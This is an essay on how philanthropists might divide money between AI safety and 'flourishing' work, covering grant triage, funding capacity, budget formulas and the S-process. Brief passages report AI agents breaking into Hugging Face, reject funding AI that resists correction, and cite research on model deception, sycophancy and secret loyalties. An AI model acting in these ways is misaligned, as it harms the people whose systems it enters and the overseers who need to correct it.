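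Keeping donors out wouldn't leave these decisions to voters, because if nobody else pays for slower thinking about these questions, AI companies' own staff will do most of it. OpenAI now has a Strategic Futures team whose stated task is to work out how free society should be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). Ball also expects governments to make much of their AI policy while rushing from one urgent problem to the next (2026, *The Silent Consensus*).

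Funders could respond by paying for open processes instead of conclusions. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Priya Shanker uses Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million attempt to reform the public schools of Newark, New Jersey, as a warning about top-down philanthropy. Shanker wonders what would have happened if the effort had started by listening to residents, then spent part of the money on local leaders, parents' groups and ways for the public to hold schools to account. Shanker admits that the schools might have done no better, but the city might have been left with some lasting civic institutions.

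A similar grant on AI might pay for a citizens' assembly on rights for digital minds, with advisers chosen by both supporters and opponents. The funder would publish the terms in advance and have no say over the recommendations. The process still wouldn't be neutral, because someone has to frame the question and decide who takes part. An assembly could also endorse something terrible, as most societies have done at some point. Its main advantage over a donor's private judgement is that people can see how it reached its answer and hold another assembly later.

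### Sorting a grant into now, later or never

A funder can sort a proposal by asking three questions in order.

1. If the grant succeeded, would it make one answer to a disputed moral question permanent? If so, the funder should never make it. Rules that only protect people's ability to change their minds, such as a ban on secret loyalties in AI, are an exception.
2. Is somebody likely to make a choice about this that is hard to reverse before much better advice is available? If not, the grant can wait.
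3. Can the funder name the people who will make the choice and explain how the grant would influence them in time? If it can't, the grant should wait until it can. If it can, the grant is worth considering now, in competition with survival work.

The exception in the first question is easy to abuse, because most people think their own values would leave everyone else free. The funder should describe the project to a well-informed person with opposing moral views and ask whether that person could accept its success. For example, a supporter and an opponent of AI rights might both accept a law that expires in ten years, but neither would accept the other side winning permanently.

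| Proposed grant | Choice it could affect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases for testing how AI models behave | The next revisions of companies' specifications | Now, if the companies will look at the results |
| Draft rules on unlawful orders to police and military AI | Governments' purchases of these systems | Now |
| Model sunset clauses for agreements on space resources | Early rules on asteroids and the Moon | Now, with a small budget |
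| A citizens' assembly on votes for digital minds | A future law | Now if a legislature has promised to respond, otherwise later |
| A general comparison of theories of wellbeing | None yet | Later |
| A detailed plan for the best use of distant galaxies | None yet | Later |
| Training AI to spread the donor's moral theory and resist correction | The values of future AI systems | Never |
| A treaty permanently denying rights to all digital minds | The legal status of digital minds | Never |

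The hardest cases are those in which somebody else is about to make a bad answer permanent. Suppose two governments are close to signing an AI-enforced treaty with a clause that would permanently deny rights to all digital minds. A funder who supports such rights may want to pay for a campaign to replace the clause with a permanent guarantee, but that campaign would fail the first question too. The funder could instead support a campaign to make the clause expire after ten years, which even some people who agree with the clause might join.

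When a funder postpones a grant, it should write down what would make it reconsider. For instance, research comparing theories of wellbeing would become urgent if an AI company announced plans to train its models to maximise users' wellbeing. The company would have to choose a definition, and philosophers might have only a few months to explain what each one leaves out.

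## Testing whether the field can use more money

Absorptive capacity is how much more money a field can take in a given period before the next grant would do less good than the funder is willing to accept. To decide on a split, the funder needs to know roughly how much more money survival work and flourishing work could each use over the next year or two.

### What runs out first

The talent shortage that people often describe in AI safety is several shortages, and each calls for a different kind of grant. More fellowships won't help a field that has plenty of researchers but nobody willing to start an organisation. For each shortage, the table gives a sign that a funder can observe.

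| What is scarce | What a funder would see |
|---|---|
| Ideas | A well-advertised call attracts capable people, but most of them propose things others are already doing |
| Founders | The funder has money and a list of projects it wants, but nobody to run them |
| Trained researchers | Organisations with money advertise the same job for months, or fill it by hiring from one another |
| Grantmakers | Good proposals wait months for someone to investigate them |
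| Organisations that can manage large sums | Grantees end the year with much of their money unspent, or ask for less than the funder offers |

If good organisations are turning away people they want to hire because they can't pay them, the field is short of money and the funder can simply give more.

A long queue of proposals could mean that there are too few grantmakers or that most of the proposals are weak. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that it had too few grantmakers. But when the team looked into what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. A funder could check its own queue by thoroughly investigating twenty waiting proposals chosen at random. If fifteen deserve money, the funder needs more grantmakers, but if only two do, it should look for founders and ideas.

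### Whether the new money is too much to absorb

Nan Ransohoff, whose essay predicted the wave of AI philanthropy, estimated that $50 billion a year would fund 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science and innovation policy and costs about $10 million a year. Together they would employ about 200,000 people. Giving away the same amount in $1 million grants would require 50,000 grants a year.

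Alexander Berger thinks there is more continuity with earlier philanthropy than this suggests. In a debate in Asterisk, Berger said the major change was in scale. An extra $40 billion a year would raise American charitable giving by less than a tenth. It equals about five Gates Foundations, and people have already built one. It is also about as much as the US government cut from foreign aid in 2025, so donors could at least fill that gap. Berger still considered starting five Gates Foundations a really big challenge.

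These precedents come mostly from health and aid, where large programmes already exist. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that in 2026 Coefficient Giving is putting $1 billion, as a one-off increase, into the charities GiveWell recommends, which can buy more bed nets and medicine. Reich suggested that undecided donors give to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people and could use enormous sums. Nothing comparable exists for making AI safe or for working out what we owe digital minds, because nearly all the money in those fields pays for skilled people and computing.

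Berger is therefore probably right about philanthropy as a whole, but Ransohoff's arithmetic is a better guide to the two aims here, although the sums are smaller. The Institute for Progress comparison implies a cost of about $250,000 per employee, so the $2.1 billion a year that survival and flourishing might together gain from the new donors would pay for about 8,400 people.

*Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), from the philanthropy adviser Geneva Global, argues that most of the social sector already has too many start-ups and pilot projects. It favours funders merging similar groups, giving them shared business services and expanding a smaller number of proven ones. This could help in AI safety, where dozens of small organisations handle their own hiring and accounts, though it wouldn't train more researchers. Work on flourishing has very few organisations to merge.

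### How survival work has absorbed more

The best evidence that survival work can use more money is that Coefficient Giving is expected to nearly triple its AI safety commitments in 2026. Much of this growth comes from larger grants and faster decisions. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made to reduce catastrophic risks came in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute, led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

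That grant and those to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI add up to about $308 million, equal to almost a third of the year's planned total. Much of the new capacity therefore comes from a few organisations that can manage large sums. If one of them expands badly, a large part of the year's money will do little good.

These figures also measure money promised, which may grow much faster than the amount of work done. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries. Higher salaries can attract people from AI companies, but they also go to staff who would have stayed anyway. If a lab raises its cost per researcher from $250,000 to $400,000 and grows from 40 researchers to 50, its budget doubles while its staff grows by a quarter.

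Coefficient Giving says limited staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. Other major funders have reported the same limit, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. 80,000 Hours thinks even doubling annual giving would require dozens of new grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, expects a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year. At those rates, granting an extra $2.1 billion a year would take between 21 and 70 people.

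Funders find even this small number of grantmakers hard to hire, because a grantmaker has to judge both a technical plan and the people who propose it, and few jobs teach both skills. Coefficient Giving was recruiting when it made these claims, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and the author's former employer. Both organizations may be right about the shortage, but they have an interest in making the job sound important.

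The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses part-time assessors. In its 2025 round, twelve of them estimated how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar, then revised their estimates after discussing them. Tallinn made similar estimates of how far to trust each assessor, and software combined his estimates with theirs. This comes close to directly testing how much money a group can use well, because an assessor who thinks a group can use $200,000 well but not $400,000 can enter that in the estimates.

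The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that the round recommended $34.33 million, compared with an earlier estimate of $10 million to $20 million. About $9.7 million depended on other donors matching it, but the remaining $24.6 million still exceeded the estimate. Most of the recommended money was for survival work. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the 89 recommended organisations, assigned 86 percent of the money to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity.

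The assessors evidently thought they had found more good uses for money than the fund expected. It is unclear whether they were right, because nobody has published a comparison of what the first and last grants achieved.

Part-time assessors can place $34 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund partly because the fund mostly chooses among groups that apply. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also look for founders and propose organisations to them, which takes much longer per dollar and helps explain why Coefficient Giving is so short of staff. 80,000 Hours describes one case in which Coefficient Giving gave seed money to two researchers leaving a major AI company. Both had other offers, and Coefficient Giving would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly. A new funder could use part-time assessors to support existing groups at once, and hire full-time staff to help create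 new ones.

Even with more grantmakers, the field would still have too few researchers. Coefficient Giving thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three people, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. TNW calls this the closest thing to an independent audit of a leading AI company's worst incident. Berger also told the news site Semafor that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep their staff. Grantees that hire from those institutes pay researchers more but don't increase the number of researchers in the field.

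The field's history gives a rough limit on how fast its funding can grow. 80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, and that Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025. At that rate, funding grows about 60 percent a year, or tenfold roughly every five years. Survival work is now growing faster than that, but it can draw on a decade of training programmes and experienced managers.

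### What flourishing work could use

Nobody has reliably counted the organisations doing flourishing work, but the public grant lists and the projects already described are enough for a rough estimate.

| Area | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Digital minds | Eleos AI; New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy |
| Long-run strategy | Forethought; Macrostrategy Research Initiative |
| Futures full of suffering | Center on Long-Term Risk |
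| AI values | Compassion Aligned Machine Learning; Meaning Alignment Institute |
| Deliberation and democratic control | AI & Democracy Foundation; AI Objectives Institute; Goodheart Labs; Civic Machines Lab; Plurality Institute; European Center for Not-For-Profit Law |
| Sharing the gains from AI | Windfall Trust |

The list has fourteen organisations, and a wider search would find more, especially in universities. Some of the fourteen also do other work, and none is dedicated to space.

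There are even fewer open calls for funding. Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds run the main ones, and two others partly cover work on flourishing. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, partly by giving more democracies influence over it. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* provides funding, office space and computing power to projects in San Francisco and Berlin, with the aim of keeping AI-driven science decentralised. Foresight also runs a fellowship and prizes, but they cover science and technology broadly.

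If the fourteen organisations have six employees each on average and spend $250,000 per employee, their combined budget is about $21 million a year. The staff numbers are a guess. This is well below the earlier estimate that funders give $55 million a year to flourishing. That estimate was probably too high, and it also included grants to individuals and other university groups.

A tenfold increase would raise the $21 million to $210 million. The table shows one way to commit nearly all of the extra $189 million within a year, based on rough cost estimates.

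| Use | Cost |
|---|---|
| Double the staff of all fourteen organisations, with new employees starting halfway through the year on average | $10 million |
| 80 one-year fellowships at $100,000 | $8 million |
| 20 new organisations at $500,000 | $10 million |
| 10 citizens' assemblies at $2 million | $20 million |
| Surveys, tests of AI models and computing | $15 million |
| 25 endowed university posts at $5 million | $125 million |

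Two-thirds of the money would go into endowments, which would produce almost no research in the first year. The other $63 million would bring the field's working budget to about four times its present size, and it is optimistic to expect the field to use even that much. The organisations have about 84 employees, who would have to train as many new colleagues while supervising 80 fellows. Finding 20 founders would be even harder, since the field has produced only about 14 organisations so far.

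The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is weak evidence that the field might struggle to use more money. Assessors on its fairness track, the closest to flourishing, recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than the $2 million to $4 million expected. Assessors on its freedom track, which had the same estimate, recommended $14 million. The lower figure doesn't show that fairness had few good applicants, because assessors could support applications from any track, and together they recommended $3.6 million for projects aimed only at fairness. With three assessors on each track, the gap may reflect their tastes.

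Money doesn't seem to be the main limit for Forethought either, since it already had some funding when Neel Nanda supported it. Money may limit smaller groups more, and a funder can find out by asking each one what it would do with two and five times its budget. An organisation is probably ready to grow if it can name the people it would hire, and probably isn't if it simply multiplies every line of its budget.

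The field would look larger if funders counted groups that don't use its vocabulary. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* argues that when funders say a group can't absorb money, they often mean that they don't trust it to manage money well. Its examples are housing campaigners, but civic groups that run public deliberations may face the same distrust. These groups know how to recruit a representative panel and could learn about AI faster than AI researchers could learn to run an assembly. A funder would still have to persuade them to take up questions such as votes for digital minds, which may seem far from their usual work.

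### Buying AI labour instead of hiring people

A funder who can't find enough researchers can already pay for AI systems to do some research. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve several safety scores at once without much loss of the models' general ability.

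The agents' best methods significantly reduced the faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations that test a model's behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because each researcher had only one attempt. But the agents did no better when they started with the researchers' ideas, so they may not need expert guidance on this kind of problem.

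AI systems are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from chance. These were probably among the easier choices, because the experienced researchers had discussed their disagreements and the test kept only judgements they were very confident in.

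A funder can therefore buy a lot of AI labour for problems with a good measure of success, but shouldn't expect it to replace grantmakers or research directors yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how relying on AI too early could produce research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. This would be worse than finding no solution, because the researchers would wrongly believe they had succeeded.

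Answers to moral questions are harder to check than either kind of safety research. No benchmark can measure whether a digital mind's suffering counts as much as a person's. A high score on a test of agreement with philosophers would show only that a model can predict their opinions, and philosophers disagree about many of the questions that matter most. An error in alignment research may eventually show up in how a model behaves, but people who accept a mistaken moral conclusion may never notice the error, because they will judge the results using the same mistaken belief.

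Flourishing work still includes many tasks that people can check. AI can search for laws that conflict with a draft bill, find gaps in an argument, or test whether a model gives different moral advice when a user rewords the question. It can also summarise thousands of public comments, and the commenters can say whether the summary is fair. Some judgements in survival work are very hard to check, such as which approach to alignment will still work on much more capable systems.

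The tasks that remain for people limit how much AI labour can help. If people must do a share p of the work, AI can multiply each person's output by at most 1/p, even if it is free and instant. The limit is tenfold if people do a tenth of the work and twofold if they do half. With a twofold limit, the 84 people in the flourishing organisations could do at most as much as 168 do now. A funder that wants more from AI labour in this field should pay for people who can check the AI's work as well as for computing.

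### Building capacity

A funder that finds a shortage can try to fix it, but most fixes take more than a year. The costs and delays below are rough planning figures.

| Method | Cost | Time until it adds useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | $5 million to $20 million | 3 to 12 months |
| Fellowship | $50,000 to $150,000 per person | 1 to 3 years |
| Seed grant | $200,000 to $1 million per organisation | 1 to 2 years |
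| Prize | $100,000 to $20 million | A few weeks for ideas, a year or more for results |
| New allocator | $2.5 million a year for ten staff | 6 to 18 months |
| Endowed post | $5 million | 1 to 2 years |

An open call is the quickest way to find out whether good ideas and capable people exist. The Astralis Foundation expected its application to take less than an hour and promised a final decision within eight weeks. With typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million, its $10 million could support between five and 100 projects. The main drawback for the funder is the time needed to read applications, since a single call can bring in 500, according to 80,000 Hours.

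Fellowships help when a field has too few trained researchers. MATS, which trains people for AI safety research, received its first grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019, for $250,000. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100. A fellowship on flourishing that grew as quickly would reach that size in the early 2030s. Adding one to an organisation that already has good supervisors would be faster. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for example, had considered a policy fellowship but started one only after Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, persuaded it to.

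Seed grants let a funder try out founders cheaply, and a few of the groups they start may grow far beyond their first budget. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy* describes a Vermont housing trust that began with $200,000 from the city of Burlington and now holds 3,000 affordable properties. Many more small groups never grow, so a funder should expect to close or merge most of what it starts.

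Prizes let a funder pay only for success, but someone has to define success first. Success is easier to define for a method of detecting deception in AI models than for a theory of which digital minds matter morally. In moral research, a prize for the best objection to a popular view may work better than one for the right answer, because judges can recognise a strong objection without agreeing on which view is right.

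New allocators could relieve the shortage of grantmakers, but only if they bring in new people. If they hire experienced grantmakers from existing allocators, those allocators have to find replacements. The OpenAI Foundation, which describes its team as still small, is hiring for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations. It has recruited Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI and disease, and Hazell has moved from Coefficient Giving to Astralis.

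A funder can also do without a large staff. The American Fund for Public Service, which supported civil rights and labour causes in the early twentieth century, spent only about $67,000 on its own operations in a decade because leaders of the causes it funded helped to run it. A funder of flourishing work could similarly give researchers small budgets to grant to others. Researchers know the field well, but they would often be judging friends and rivals, so the funder should publish every grant and bar researchers from funding their own organisations.

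The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 non-profits, or about $307,000 each on average. The foundation could fund so many because the country has thousands of established community organisations. A funder trying to do the same for digital minds would run out of recipients almost at once.

Endowed posts are the slowest method and the hardest to reverse. At a 5 percent annual payout, $5 million funds one researcher at $250,000 a year indefinitely. The post gives young researchers some assurance that the field will last, and its funding will survive a fall in AI share prices if the university invests the money elsewhere. But if AI takes over most academic research within fifteen years, the funder will have paid for many years of work that nobody needs. A ten-year post costs about half as much and avoids most of that risk.

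### What can go wrong when money moves too fast

The closest historical case is the Future Fund, which FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried largely funded. It launched in February 2022 and planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) presented the first year as a test of ways to give away money on a large scale. They wanted projects that could grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

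The team had four members, including MacAskill, and no specialists in charge of particular fields. It ran a three-week open call for applications, gave independent grantmakers budgets to spend as they chose, and held a one-week competition for project ideas. The day after the launch, a commenter asked what a new fund could add if Open Philanthropy already had more money than good projects. Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, hoped that the open call and the independent grantmakers would lead to projects that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

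About 1,700 applications arrived. A month after the deadline, the team was still working on only about 30 of the more complicated ones. If the four had done all the reading themselves and nothing else, they would have had about 25 minutes for each application. One commenter had warned that a small team judging quickly might rely on applicants' reputations, which would favour people at famous universities and well-known effective altruist groups. The speed also caused smaller problems. For example, one applicant who had submitted two proposals received a rejection that didn't specify which one it was for.

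Others worried about how so much money would affect the movement around the fund. In April 2022, George Rosenfeld published a warning, listed on the Effective Altruism Forum's *EA funding* page, that spending freely could damage effective altruism's reputation and its thinking. A month later, in *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill warned that effective altruists could fund harmful or mediocre projects and spoil what was good about their culture, or could be too timid and miss what the money made possible. He thought timidity was harder to notice and might be the more likely mistake.

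FTX collapsed that November. The Future Fund's team resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients of FTX money later had to return it to the company's bankruptcy estate. Organisations that had hired people because of those promises needed other donors.

Fast grantmaking didn't cause this, since the money would have vanished however carefully the team had chosen its grants. Slower grants might have left more projects with nothing. The mistake was letting so many organisations expand at once on money that one donor had promised but not yet paid, and speed made that mistake worse. The fund was supposed to test whether 25-minute decisions picked worse projects than careful decisions did, but it collapsed before anyone could follow its grantees for long enough to find out.

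Zuckerberg's school reform in Newark is better evidence that haste itself can do harm. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy* recounts that residents first heard about the reform on Oprah Winfrey's television show, and that the plan relied on expensive consultants. A fast campaign for AI rights could meet similar resistance, and a poor first attempt might make legislators unwilling to reconsider the subject for years.

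Some of today's growth depends on AI companies' share prices, much as the Future Fund's grants depended on FTX. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) considers a fall of about 80 percent in the leading companies' value or revenue within two years. A commenter on the draft reported an estimate of 10 percent from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI.

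An organisation can prepare for a loss of funding while it grows. It can rent computing by the month, hire some researchers on fixed terms, and keep enough cash to pay everyone for six months after its grants stop. A lab with 50 employees at $250,000 each would need a reserve of about $6 million. Funders often dislike grantees holding this much idle cash, so they should agree on the reserve when they make the grant and exclude it when they later check for unspent money.

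## Setting and revising a budget, with three worked examples

A funder can turn its judgements into a yearly budget in five steps.

1. Estimate what other funders will pay out for survival (X) and for flourishing (Y) next year, allowing for how they will react to the funder's own plans.
2. Choose a low, middle and high guess for the elasticities a and b.
3. Add the funder's own budget (G) and work out the target, using flourishing's best share of the field's money, b/(a + b). The funder should give flourishing (X + Y + G) × b/(a + b) − Y, or nothing if the result is negative, or its whole budget if the result is larger than that. The rest goes to survival.
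4. Cap each amount at what the field can use well this year.
5. Decide whether to save what is left, spend it on building capacity, or move it to the other aim.

The first step is hard because other funders' plans change quickly. In a March 2026 letter, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not rise dramatically that year because some teams would be busy helping to start new organisations. Later that year, Coefficient Giving expected to nearly triple its AI safety commitments. A new funder who relied on the March letter would have underestimated survival funding by hundreds of millions of dollars.

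For the second step, a funder can ask what would happen if total spending on an aim doubled. The three worked examples use the same illustrative inputs, and "low" means low for flourishing.

| Illustrative input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of S (a) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Elasticity of F (b) | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Others' spending on survival | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
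| Others' spending on flourishing | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Extra money survival work can use well | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Extra money flourishing work can use well | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million |

If S is 0.8, doubling survival spending would remove about 8 percent of the remaining risk in the low case, 6 percent in the middle case and 3 percent in the high case. If F is 10 percent, doubling flourishing spending would raise F by about 0.003, 0.007 or 0.028 percentage points in those cases, respectively.

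These inputs reflect scepticism about flourishing work. If Forethought's tractability gap of 10 to 100 times refers to the share of each problem that a given percentage increase in spending would solve, b should be between about 0.4 and 3.5 times a. Only the high case reaches the bottom of that range, so a funder persuaded by Forethought should use larger values of b.

The caps are guesses too, and they can change within a year. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team decided that the field's main limits were now money and skilled people rather than useful research ideas. According to Berger, the team then raised its giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

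### An AI company employee with $5 million

Suppose an employee has put $5 million into a donor-advised fund and plans to grant $1 million this year, a rate that suits someone who thinks transformative AI could well arrive within five years. Like other small donors, the employee should give the whole $1 million to the aim with the higher marginal return, which they can find by comparing a/X with b/Y.

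- In the low case, a dollar does twice as much good in survival work, so flourishing gets nothing.
- In the middle case, a dollar does 1.5 times as much good in flourishing work, which gets the whole $1 million.
- In the high case, it does 12 times as much good there, and flourishing again gets everything.

In the middle case, survival would win instead if the employee could find even one survival grant twice as good as the field's usual next grant. Coefficient Giving's staff say in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that they can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants Good Ventures pays for. Some are for groups that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, such as certain conservative policy organisations. In the high case, survival would lose even with a grant five times as good.

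Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors when it made this claim, and it may have filled some of those gaps since. Flourishing work probably has similar bargains, because Good Ventures may be unable to fund much of it. With the two aims this close, the employee should compare the best grant available on each side instead of relying on field averages.

The other $4 million stays in the account. The employee should avoid investing it in the employer's shares, since a fall in their price would probably reduce the employee's future gifts as well.

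### A family foundation giving $100 million a year

With the foundation's money included, the field has $1.96 billion.

In the low case, the best total for flourishing is $32 million. Other funders already give it $60 million, so the foundation should give all $100 million to survival.

In the middle case, the best share for flourishing is $93 million. The foundation should give it the missing $33 million, which is within the $40 million cap, and give survival $67 million.

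In the high case, the best share is $560 million, so the formula gives the foundation's whole budget to flourishing. But the flourishing field can use only $60 million more this year. The foundation could move the other $40 million to survival, but by these numbers a dollar of ordinary flourishing work does six times as much good as a dollar of survival work. Building capacity for flourishing is therefore the better choice if it is more than a sixth as effective as ordinary flourishing grants. The $40 million could endow eight university posts, or pay for about sixteen posts lasting ten years each.

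The foundation doesn't know which case is right, and shouldn't just pick the middle one. If it thinks all three are equally likely, it should use the average elasticities in the formula, 0.02 for a and about 0.0018 for b, and the whole budget goes to flourishing. If it assigns a probability of 60 percent to the low case, 30 percent to the middle and 10 percent to the high, flourishing gets about $15 million. Trustees who disagree about how to split the budget may find it easier to argue about these probabilities than about the final amounts.

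### A foundation able to give $5 billion a year

Under the formula, this foundation would give flourishing $52 million in the low case, $267 million in the middle case and $1.9 billion in the high case, and the rest to survival. But survival can use only $1 billion and flourishing only $20 million to $60 million, which leaves almost $4 billion that neither can use.

Suppose it spends $500 million of this on capacity, such as training programmes, new organisations and new grantmaking teams. It can divide that sum in the same proportions the formula would have given for the whole $5 billion.

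| Millions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing: grants for this year's work | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Flourishing: building capacity | 5 | 27 | 190 |
| Survival: grants for this year's work | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Survival: building capacity | 495 | 473 | 310 |
| Left over | 3,480 | 3,460 | 3,440 |

The foundation would keep about $3.5 billion in every case, which is uncomfortable for a funder who thinks catastrophe could come within a few years. Raising the caps would therefore help the foundation much more than refining its elasticities. If it found a way for safety researchers to use another $500 million well, for instance by paying for AI labour and people to check the results, it could increase this year's spending on survival work by half.

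A private foundation can't keep the $5 billion if that is its legal minimum payout on $100 billion of assets. Most of it will then have to go to other causes that can absorb it, such as cash transfers to poor people.

### Why the three splits differ

| Amount to flourishing | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee granting $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Family foundation granting $100 million | $0 | $33 million | $100 million |
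| Foundation able to give $5 billion | $25 million | $67 million | $250 million |

In the middle case, flourishing gets 100 percent of the employee's money, 33 percent of the family foundation's and 1.3 percent of the largest foundation's, although all three funders have the same beliefs about the world. The employee's gift doesn't use up the good opportunities, so a small difference in marginal returns decides where all of it goes. The family foundation's gift is more than 1.5 times the size of the whole flourishing field, so marginal returns in the two areas become equal before the foundation has spent its full budget. The largest foundation runs out of capable recipients long before it can give the amounts the formula recommends.

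So if one funder says publicly that it gives 1 percent of its money to flourishing and another says it gives everything, that is weak evidence that they disagree. For the same reason, a small donor shouldn't copy a large funder's percentages.

### Choosing who picks the grants

A funder that hires its own staff gets the most control. At the rates Coefficient Giving expects of new grantmakers, the family foundation would need one to four grantmakers, and the largest foundation would need 15 to 50 for the $1.5 billion it spends. Hiring them is difficult. Berger writes that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies and think safety work there would do about as much good as grantmaking.

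Staff are most useful for creating grants that don't exist yet. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grants began with an employee recruiting a founder or effectively building the organisation, and Berger thinks they were far better than its marginal grants. The budget formula doesn't account for such grants, because it divides money between fields as they are now. But Berger also warns of funders who believe they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors, which is a particular danger in flourishing work because nobody knows the answers there.

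A pooled fund takes the least effort. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $700, and made six grants that year, on AI policy and research. Donors giving more than $100,000 can use Longview's private funds, including one for digital sentience. These funds report only to their donors, which lets them support confidential or riskier projects but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

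Donors who want a say in each grant can ask an allocator to prepare a list of possible grants. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and security, and offers this service to people giving at least $250,000 a year. The employee's $1 million would qualify. However, an adviser whose organisation has no programme for flourishing is unlikely to suggest many grants for it, so a donor in the middle or high case should ask for those grants explicitly or find a second adviser.

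SoGive, which advises major donors, has published a template based on worldview diversification for agreeing on a funding strategy. If a family foundation's trustees disagree, it could help them decide how to divide the money before they choose anyone to carry out the plan.

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, short for "simulation process", lets several funders share several assessors without anyone having to agree. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains most clearly how it works, and the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* adds some details.

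1. Organisations apply. To be sure of a place in the round, an applicant first needs a speculation grant, an early payment approved by one of a group of trusted individuals.
2. The funders agree on four to twelve assessors, whom the fund calls Recommenders.
3. Each assessor draws a value curve for an application, which shows how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received any given amount.
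4. The funders draw similar curves for the assessors, showing how much good they expect from the next dollar each assessor directs. These curves set the assessors' budgets.
5. Software gives the assessors turns. On each turn, it assigns some money to the application where that assessor's curve is highest, counting what everyone has assigned so far.
6. The assessors meet to discuss their disagreements. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many as they like. They then revise their curves and the software recalculates, until the last meeting.
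7. The funders make final adjustments and decide whether to pay.

This invented example shows how to turn the curves into grants. Ana and Ben, two assessors whom a funder trusts equally, have $600,000 to assign in $100,000 steps. The table shows how much good each assessor thinks the first, second and third $100,000 would do.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lab | 10, 7, 4 | 6, 3, 1 |
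| Auditing group | 8, 5, 2 | 7, 4, 1 |
| Digital minds group | 3, 1, 0 | 12, 9, 5 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the safety lab, a grant she scores at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the digital minds group, which he scores at 12. Ana then gives the auditing group its first $100,000, her best remaining choice at 8, and Ben gives the digital minds group its second, his best remaining choice at 9. In the last round, Ana gives the lab its second $100,000, which she scores at 7, and Ben gives the digital minds group its third, which he scores at 5. The lab ends up with $200,000, the auditing group with $100,000 and the digital minds group with $300,000.

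Ben also wanted to fund the auditing group, but Ana funded it first, so Ben's money could go to the project that Ana hardly valued. If the software had averaged their scores instead, each applicant would have received $200,000. If the funder had trusted only Ana, the digital minds group would have received $100,000.

The process therefore favours projects that at least one assessor is excited about, as the fund intended. This suits flourishing work, because most assessors may be indifferent to it. In 2025, for example, the AI & Democracy Foundation's entire $195,000 came from the three assessors on the fairness track, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's breakdown. But one assessor's mistake can also get a project funded. That year the fund added a simulated assessor whose curves were the average of everyone else's. The simulated assessor directed $3.6 million of the $34.3 million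 recommended.

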